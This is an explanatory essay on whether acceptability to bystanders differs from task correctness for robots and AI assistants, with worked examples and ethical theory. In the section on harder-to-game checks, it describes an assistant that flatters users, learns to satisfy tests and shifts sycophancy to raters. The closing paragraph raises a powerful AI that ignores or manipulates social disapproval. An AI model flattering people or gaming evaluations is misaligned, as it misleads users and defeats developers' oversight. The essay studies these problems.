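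Some researchers call cuteness a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) summarizes an argument by Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell that affection for a cute robot can mask features that invade people's privacy. Owners who feel like the robot's caregivers may also overestimate their control over it. Lacey and Caudwell write in The Conversation that the home robots they studied all seemed deliberately weakened, for instance by lacking limbs or speech. Perugia and colleagues add that a robot's big eyes often hide its cameras.

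People with dementia may be less able to see past such features. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review, found that large eyes, rounded faces and soft textures were common in robots for this group. It suggests that the emotional response to these features could override a person's understanding that the robot is a machine. But the robot's purpose may be to comfort, and a soothing toy isn't manipulative merely because it is soft. The charge of manipulation is much stronger when the design hides something that would change the person's mind, such as a camera, or leads them to overestimate what the robot can safely do.

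### Checks that are harder to game

A developer can keep some measures out of training and use them only as tests. Ben's assistant might learn from users' ratings, for example, while a separate team checks how often it tells both sides of a dispute that they did nothing wrong. This approach fails if the test shares the training signal's flaw, as the A/B test of GPT-4o apparently did.

A separate measure can also become a target even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an assistant that are all equally sycophantic, tests each one with a typical random error of 2 percentage points, and releases the version with the best score. On average, that version will look about 3.7 points less sycophantic than it really is. If the developer keeps choosing versions this way, they will also favour any that do well on the test but flatter people in ways the test doesn't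 cover. Developers can reduce both problems by keeping a final set of questions that nobody uses to choose between versions, and running them on the product the public uses.

Developers could also ask bystanders for ratings. The choice of raters can change what training rewards, since Chatbot Arena's users and Community Alignment's raters disagreed about invalid moral claims, though the two groups also rated different questions under different instructions. A developer could ask some raters to read the advice to Ben as if they were his sister. They would probably notice if the advice never mentioned her, but they would still be guessing what she thought. Asking the real sister would mean showing her what Ben had said in private. If her approval became the training goal, the assistant could also learn to be sycophantic towards her instead of Ben, taking her side whether or not she was right.

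Flattery often changes what people say more easily than what they do. Whether someone apologizes after getting advice is therefore more informative than whether they enjoyed the conversation. But developers have to choose the right behaviour to measure. Measuring return visits could reward sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic assistant. Rewarding an assistant for every apology might lead it to push people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong.

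Developers could also wait before asking users for ratings. Cheng and colleagues collected theirs right after the conversation or the reply, before anyone could know how the advice would turn out. A month later, Ben might rate the same answer lower because his sister has stopped calling. Waiting makes training slower, and many users won't respond, particularly those who have stopped using the assistant. Even a thoughtful late rating depends on what the user has learned in the meantime. If the assistant has convinced Ben that his sister is unreasonable, he may take her silence as proof that it was right.

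## Whether acceptability is a separate criterion from correctness

Ben asked his assistant for an opinion and got one, so by the terms of his request it did its job. His sister could still reasonably object to the advice. The case for treating acceptability as a criterion separate from task correctness rests on three premises:

1. A machine can do its task correctly, keep everyone physically safe and still be unacceptable to the people around it.
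2. The people who judge whether it is acceptable are often not the people who set the task.
3. Their judgement matters even when ignoring it would not harm the task.

If all three are true, testing only the task will miss faults that matter. Observation can show how machines behave and who has to put up with them. Whether bystanders' judgement matters for its own sake is a moral question, so a case can only make the answer clearer.

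### Three cases

Wenzel and Probst's simulated robot, which never gives way, reaches its goal without a collision when the simulated person steps aside, but collides when the person doesn't. With an emergency stop, it would halt just short of anyone who stayed put and still leave all the ordinary avoiding to other people. It would then be a better example of a robot that is correct and safe but seems unacceptable. The simulation can't show whether people mind, because a simulated person has no opinions. In the Michigan hallway, real people gave the worst ratings to the controller that did the least avoiding, although every controller was taking the robot to the same place. Wenzel and Probst expect such annoyance to grow as robots make up more of the traffic.

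The people who set a robot's task can differ from the people who live with the result. In Brown and colleagues' study of airport cleaning robots, cleaners started the robots and chose where the robots would work. Passengers knew nothing about the machines and had to rely on ordinary expectations about how things move. Passengers who disliked the task could walk around the robot but couldn't change what it did.

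The two groups are sometimes the same person. Someone who lives alone with a robot vacuum cleaner both sets its schedule and hears its noise. If the noise bothers them at breakfast, they can change the schedule, so correctness and acceptability are hard to separate. A second person in the home is enough to make the two criteria distinct again, as the example of Nadia and Tom showed.

To test whether bystanders' judgement matters for its own sake, suppose an airport cleaning robot makes a passenger drag her luggage around it. The floor gets clean, and she never complains or uses the airport again. If her judgement matters only through its effect on the cleaning, nothing has gone wrong, but most people would probably say that something small has. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, defends the related principle that anyone exposed to a risk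 from technology has a moral right to know about it and to consent. A detour is a burden but not much of a risk, so the principle helps the passenger only if burdens give people a weaker version of the same right. This premise is the easiest of the three to reject.

### Could a complete specification include it?

An engineer might say that the never-yielding robot isn't correct at all, because its specification should have counted upsetting people as poor performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* takes this approach, defining a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. Comfort, legibility and politeness become extra objectives, weighted according to context. The planner in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate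 the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* similarly penalises poor legibility as well as unsafe or inefficient motion.

The objection that nobody could write such a specification is weaker than it used to be. In a well-known example from 2016, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, and researchers expected it to be very hard to write down all the common sense this takes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that a language model already contains the information that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to somebody. A developer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

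A better reply is to ask how anyone would check the extra clause. A hospital robot required to stay 0.8 metres from people can comply and still unnerve a visitor by following her down a corridor at exactly that distance. To check a requirement that people nearby find the robot acceptable, someone has to ask them. Acceptability is then part of the specification, but checking it still requires separate judges and evidence.

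Whoever writes a specification can also remove the acceptability clause. If an airport deleted a line about passengers' comfort from its robot's specification, the robot would go from incorrect to correct without changing its movements, and passengers would be just as annoyed as before.

The objection is still good practical advice, since developers are more likely to budget for comfort if the specification mentions it. It also holds fully when the person affected is a partner in the task, like the people who worked with a robot arm to fill tea orders.

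### Is it only a means to an end?

Bystanders' opinions of a robot often affect results, which might be the only reason a manager sees to care about them. Lasota and Shah's participants worked faster with the robot they found more comfortable, and people who dislike a machine may avoid it, switch it off or refuse to buy it. A company that measured output and sales for long enough would therefore discover most serious objections without a separate criterion for acceptability.

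If acceptability is only a means, persuading people to stop complaining is as good as addressing the causes of their complaints, and may be cheaper. Taebi criticizes decision-makers who treat public opposition as an obstacle, and quotes a proposal to use marketing methods to "maximize the likelihood of a successful introduction" of new technologies. The concern is that these decision-makers stop asking why people reject a technology and ask only how to get them to accept it.

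A robot can also harm people whose losses never appear in the company's results. Suppose a cleaning robot saves a cleaner one hour a day but delays 2,000 passengers by three seconds each, or 100 minutes in total. The airport gains because it pays the cleaner and not the passengers. The manager could answer that a proper measure of efficiency would include the passengers' time. That concedes most of the point, because passengers would then count whether or not they affected the airport's results. The measure would still leave out harms other than lost time, such as being frightened.

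In practice, the manager's approach works fairly well when people can object effectively, but badly for workers who can't afford to leave, patients under anaesthetic, and people like Ben's sister, whose losses don't stop a flattering assistant from gaining users.

### What people accept and what is right

Bystanders can also be wrong. Neighbours might object to a robot that helps a disabled resident because they don't want to see disability. Commuters may have stopped noticing cameras they would once have protested against. A diner may be happy to sit beside someone wearing smart glasses because she doesn't know the glasses are recording. Using people's opinions as a criterion could therefore mean accepting their prejudices, habits and mistakes.

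Taebi separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. Social acceptance is the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology. Ethical acceptability is a matter of reflecting on the moral issues the technology raises. The judgement of the people affected is different from both, as an AI note-taker in a team meeting illustrates:

| | Question | What an evaluator might find |
|---|---|---|
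| Acceptance | Do people use it or put up with it? | Everyone stays in the meeting |
| Acceptability | Do the people affected judge it fit to go on around them? | Half say anonymously that it shouldn't record |
| Ethical acceptability | Is it justified once someone has considered the moral issues? | The transcript exposes an absent colleague's illness, which nobody present had considered |

Taebi's examples show how consent can mislead. When a company in Louisiana invited communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", they did, but the company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium. It also consulted communities further away instead of those closest to the proposed sites. In another example, several countries share one store for nuclear waste. This could protect future generations better, because engineers could choose the safest rock from a larger area. But a poor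 country might agree to host the store mainly because it needed the money, and future generations, who also have a stake, can't be asked.

*Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects for turning waste water into drinking water and concludes that even an ideal participation strategy can't ensure ethical acceptability.

These cases show that bystanders' approval doesn't make an action right. Task correctness doesn't either, since an assistant can correctly fill in a fraudulent tax return. Ethics is therefore a further check on both criteria and gives no reason to merge them. *Follow the Norm* (2026) also points out that a system can cause harm by following a social norm, for instance when strict honesty leads it to disclose private information. It can also do good by breaking one, as when it reports fraud despite a norm of loyalty.

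Taebi gives three reasons for consulting people even though they can be wrong: their right to a say in risks that others impose on them, the diversity of moral views in a democracy, and their knowledge of local conditions. Because of that local knowledge, a frightened bystander may have noticed something the engineers missed.

Taebi suggests bringing opinion and ethics together through wide reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls developed. People compare their judgements about a particular case with general principles and moral theories, and revise whatever fits badly until all three support one another. Suppose the neighbours say that the disabled resident's robot shouldn't use the lift, on the principle that nobody should have to share a lift with a large machine. But they already share it with another resident's electric wheelchair, and banning that would violate equal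 access. They have to drop the objection or find a better reason, such as that the robot blocks the doors. That reason could survive the process, but a wish not to see a disabled neighbour probably couldn't.

Taebi adapts this approach from another philosopher, Ibo van de Poel, but defines acceptance and acceptability differently. For Taebi, acceptance consists of people's judgements about a particular case, ethical acceptability comes from applying moral theory to it, and principles connect the two. As Taebi describes van de Poel's view, people reach acceptance by fitting their principles to judgements they take as given. Acceptability requires them to question those judgements as well, so it already includes acceptance. On Taebi's definition, an ethicist could assess a robot without speaking to any bystanders, which is why Taebi insists on combining ethical analysis with studies of opinion.

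The method requires people who are willing to reflect and reconsider, and Taebi accepts that they may never agree. A passenger running for a plane won't take part, so designers would have to use it beforehand with people who represent passengers. Taebi also suggests having everyone answer as if the waste were coming to their own community. Designers could similarly ask the buyer of a home robot to judge it as if a housemate had bought it.

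### Does the most easily disturbed person get a veto?

Almost any machine will upset somebody, so a rule that required everyone's approval would keep nearly all robots out of public places, which would hurt people who need them. It would also reward whoever complained most. Taebi cites a similar warning from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who notes that informed consent normally gives each person a veto. A veto suits a single patient, but it isn't realistic for an engineering project that affects thousands.

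But a criterion doesn't have to require unanimity. Evaluators count a robot's errors without rejecting it for a single one, and they can treat objections the same way. Hansson, quoted in van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025), proposes a different standard for risk, under which imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if, and only if, it is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking" from which she benefits. Someone might dislike a particular hospital robot and still benefit from a system in which robots deliver everyone's medicine quickly.

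Relying on people to step aside for a robot is inequitable because the burden falls repeatedly on wheelchair users, who may have no room to do so. They may be a very small minority, but they object because of what the robot does to them, not because they are easily upset. Evaluators should therefore ask why someone objects as well as how strongly.

One person's refusal should sometimes be decisive. A care robot shouldn't wash a resident who says no, even if many other residents like being washed by it. The resident is deciding what happens to their own body, and their refusal doesn't stop anyone else from using the robot.

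### The crash-cart robot

When speed and consideration for others conflict, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a crash-cart robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where politeness matters less than success. A robot delivering mail in the same hospital should weigh politeness and speed differently.

Suppose the crash-cart robot meets a group of visitors in a corridor and has four options, all within physical safety limits. Similar visitors, who didn't know that the robot might be on an emergency run, have already rated the acceptability of each option from 0 to 10.

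| Behaviour | Time to reach the doctor | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through without warning | 30 seconds | 1 |
| Sound a warning and drive through | 32 seconds | 4 |
| Slow down and steer around the group | 40 seconds | 6 |
| Wait for the group to pass | 60 seconds | 9 |

A **weighted sum** turns both measures into a single cost. If *t* is the time in seconds and *a* is the acceptability rating, the robot picks the option with the lowest value of

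$$t + k(10-a)$$

where *k* is the number of seconds that one point of acceptability is worth. With *k* = 1, the costs are 39, 38, 44 and 61, so the robot sounds a warning and drives through.

A **minimum threshold** rules out any option rated below a certain level, say 5, and the robot takes the fastest of the rest. It slows down and steers around the group.

A **strict order of priority** puts speed first and considers acceptability only to break a tie. The robot drives through without warning.

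The three rules therefore produce three different behaviours from the same numbers, and each has a weakness. The weighted sum depends heavily on *k*, which nobody can measure directly. When *k* is below about 0.67, the robot gives no warning. Between 4 and 6.67 it steers around the group, and above 6.67 it waits, which might suit a mail robot. The weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in speed make up for any amount of distress.

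The threshold prevents this, but it can be too rigid. The robot spends an extra eight seconds steering around the visitors because the warning option scored 4 instead of 5, a delay that could matter to someone whose heart has stopped. In a very crowded corridor, every option might fall below the threshold, so the robot would need another rule to avoid freezing.

The strict order is the least sensible of the three in this case. The robot saves two seconds by giving no warning, and it would make the same choice to save a hundredth of a second. The hospital could treat times within five seconds of the fastest as equal, and the robot would then sound the warning. But choosing five seconds instead of ten means deciding how much delay to accept for the sake of consideration, a decision the strict order was supposed to avoid.

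The example also shows that politeness and acceptability are different. People don't usually think an ambulance is behaving badly when it makes them pull over. If the visitors recognized the warning as a sign of a medical emergency, they might rate that option 8 instead of 4. It would then pass the threshold, and the robot would make the same choice as under the weighted sum. The robot would be less polite in order to be faster, but the visitors would still judge its behaviour fit for the setting. This works only if they can tell there is an emergency, so the hospital would have to stop its mail robots from using the same sound.

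### Choosing a rule

Van de Poel shows that the same difficulty arises when people are unsure which moral theory is right. In his example, a government choosing a pandemic lockdown has 30% confidence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 20% in a libertarian theory. The table gives invented scores for how good each option is under each theory.

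| Option | Utilitarian | Social justice | Libertarian | Average weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown has the highest weighted average. If the options instead get three, two or one points according to their rank under each theory, a partial lockdown beats a full one by 2.3 to 2.0. If the government picks the option with the highest minimum score, no lockdown wins (10, against 5 and 0 for the others). This result depends entirely on the libertarian theory, in which the government has the least confidence. A rule meant to protect against the worst outcome can therefore let a minority view decide, much as requiring unanimity lets the most easily disturbed bystander decide.

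Van de Poel objects to the weighted average mainly because it doesn't give people a reason for the decision. An official who tells the public that a full lockdown scored 31 hasn't explained why the loss of freedom was justified. He prefers deliberation that treats moral uncertainty as one consideration among others.

A robot in a corridor has no time to deliberate, so the hospital has to do so in advance. A sensible policy would probably combine the rules. The robot would never trade away physical safety. It would also have to meet a minimum level of acceptability, with a published exception for emergencies, and would use weights only to choose among the remaining options. The hospital could explain each part of this policy to a visitor who had just jumped out of the robot's way, which would be harder with a single score.

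### A theory of appropriateness

A hospital that sets such a policy relies on people's sense of how to behave in a corridor. Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness is an attempt to explain where that sense comes from. It begins with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything people say or do to show approval or disapproval, such as a smile or a glare. A behaviour becomes a norm when strangers widely share a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative.

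People in an airport queue, for example, may disagree about religion, politics and what makes a good life, but they know to wait their turn and they glare at anyone who pushes in. To queue, they need only similar expectations about what others will disapprove of, not shared values.

People can state some norms as rules, such as laws and proverbs. Other norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are implicit, and nobody can give an exact standard for them. A robot's minimum passing distance is an attempt to turn an implicit norm into a number, which may be why a robot can keep that distance and still make people uncomfortable.

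To explain how individuals decide what to do, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the brain works somewhat like a language model, using memories and the present situation to fill in what is likely to come next. This would explain why people usually behave appropriately without thinking about it, and why they act differently with friends than with strangers, since shared history changes what is appropriate.

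The theory is partly a criticism of the usual idea of AI alignment, in which an AI system should do what the person instructing it intends. Leibo and colleagues think this idea leads people to imagine that society has a hidden common goal. They argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have laws, courts, norms and other ways to manage conflict. An assistant could therefore follow its user's intentions perfectly and still behave inappropriately towards everyone else, which supports treating acceptability as separate from correctness. But in the theory, appropriate behaviour also depends closely on the assistant's role. A comedy-writing assistant may swear and a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not, and most people would consider that part of doing each job properly.

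In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions for discussion, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They recommend giving AI systems more information about their context, letting communities customize them, updating them continually from feedback, and dividing decisions about them among several authorities. So a hospital and an airport might each set rules for their own robots, within limits set by a regulator.

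*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes socially enforced norms from values and moral judgements, each of which developers can use as a standard for AI behaviour. The distinction matters for measurement because a survey of bystanders collects their judgements, while the theory of appropriateness concerns what they openly approve or disapprove of. Many airport passengers may think badly of a robot and say nothing. Even if they glare, the robot will not change its behaviour unless it is designed to detect such disapproval.

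People also can't sanction behaviour they don't see. Daniel can't show disapproval of an email about his chemotherapy if he doesn't know it exists. The 2025 essay adopts Nissenbaum's contextual integrity as its account of privacy, and the email would be inappropriate by that standard. But an assistant that needs more context to behave well also needs more personal information, which gives it more to leak. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and call for safeguards such as processing data on the user's own device.

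### Objections to the theory

Norms can be unjust, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. People once considered slavery appropriate. In a more recent example they cite, women volunteer more often than men for necessary but unrewarding tasks, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often when asked. An office assistant that learned this norm might keep asking women to take the minutes. The theory can explain why nobody in the meeting objects, but deciding that the assistant should stop requires an ethical judgement of the kind Taebi describes.

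A related worry is that the theory leads to relativism, because each community's norms would be right for that community. Leibo and colleagues reply that living together depends on some widely held rules, including fair procedures and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these rules as practical necessities, not timeless truths. Someone who thinks that atrocities are simply wrong will find this unsatisfying, because the case against atrocities then seems to depend on what keeps a society stable.

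*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) instead looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. It considers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness a reasonable minimum for chatbots. Leibo and colleagues doubt that such principles can be neutral, because designers will interpret them through their own culture. They also think an AI system meant to suit everyone ends up sounding like a customer service representative. But bystanders may need a common minimum more than users do. A traveller passing through an airport, for example, can't customize its robots and may not know the local norms.

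Alignment researchers can also object that the theory misunderstands their worry. Many already accept that people have different values, but fear that a very powerful AI system might not respect even the few wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as not being killed. Social disapproval would do little to restrain a system that could ignore or manipulate it. Leibo and colleagues answer that society needs decentralized feedback that gets stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, and institutions that stop any one party from gaining overwhelming power, but they say much less about how to build either. The problem is less serious for a cleaning robot, because the cleaners can switch it off if it ignores the passengers.
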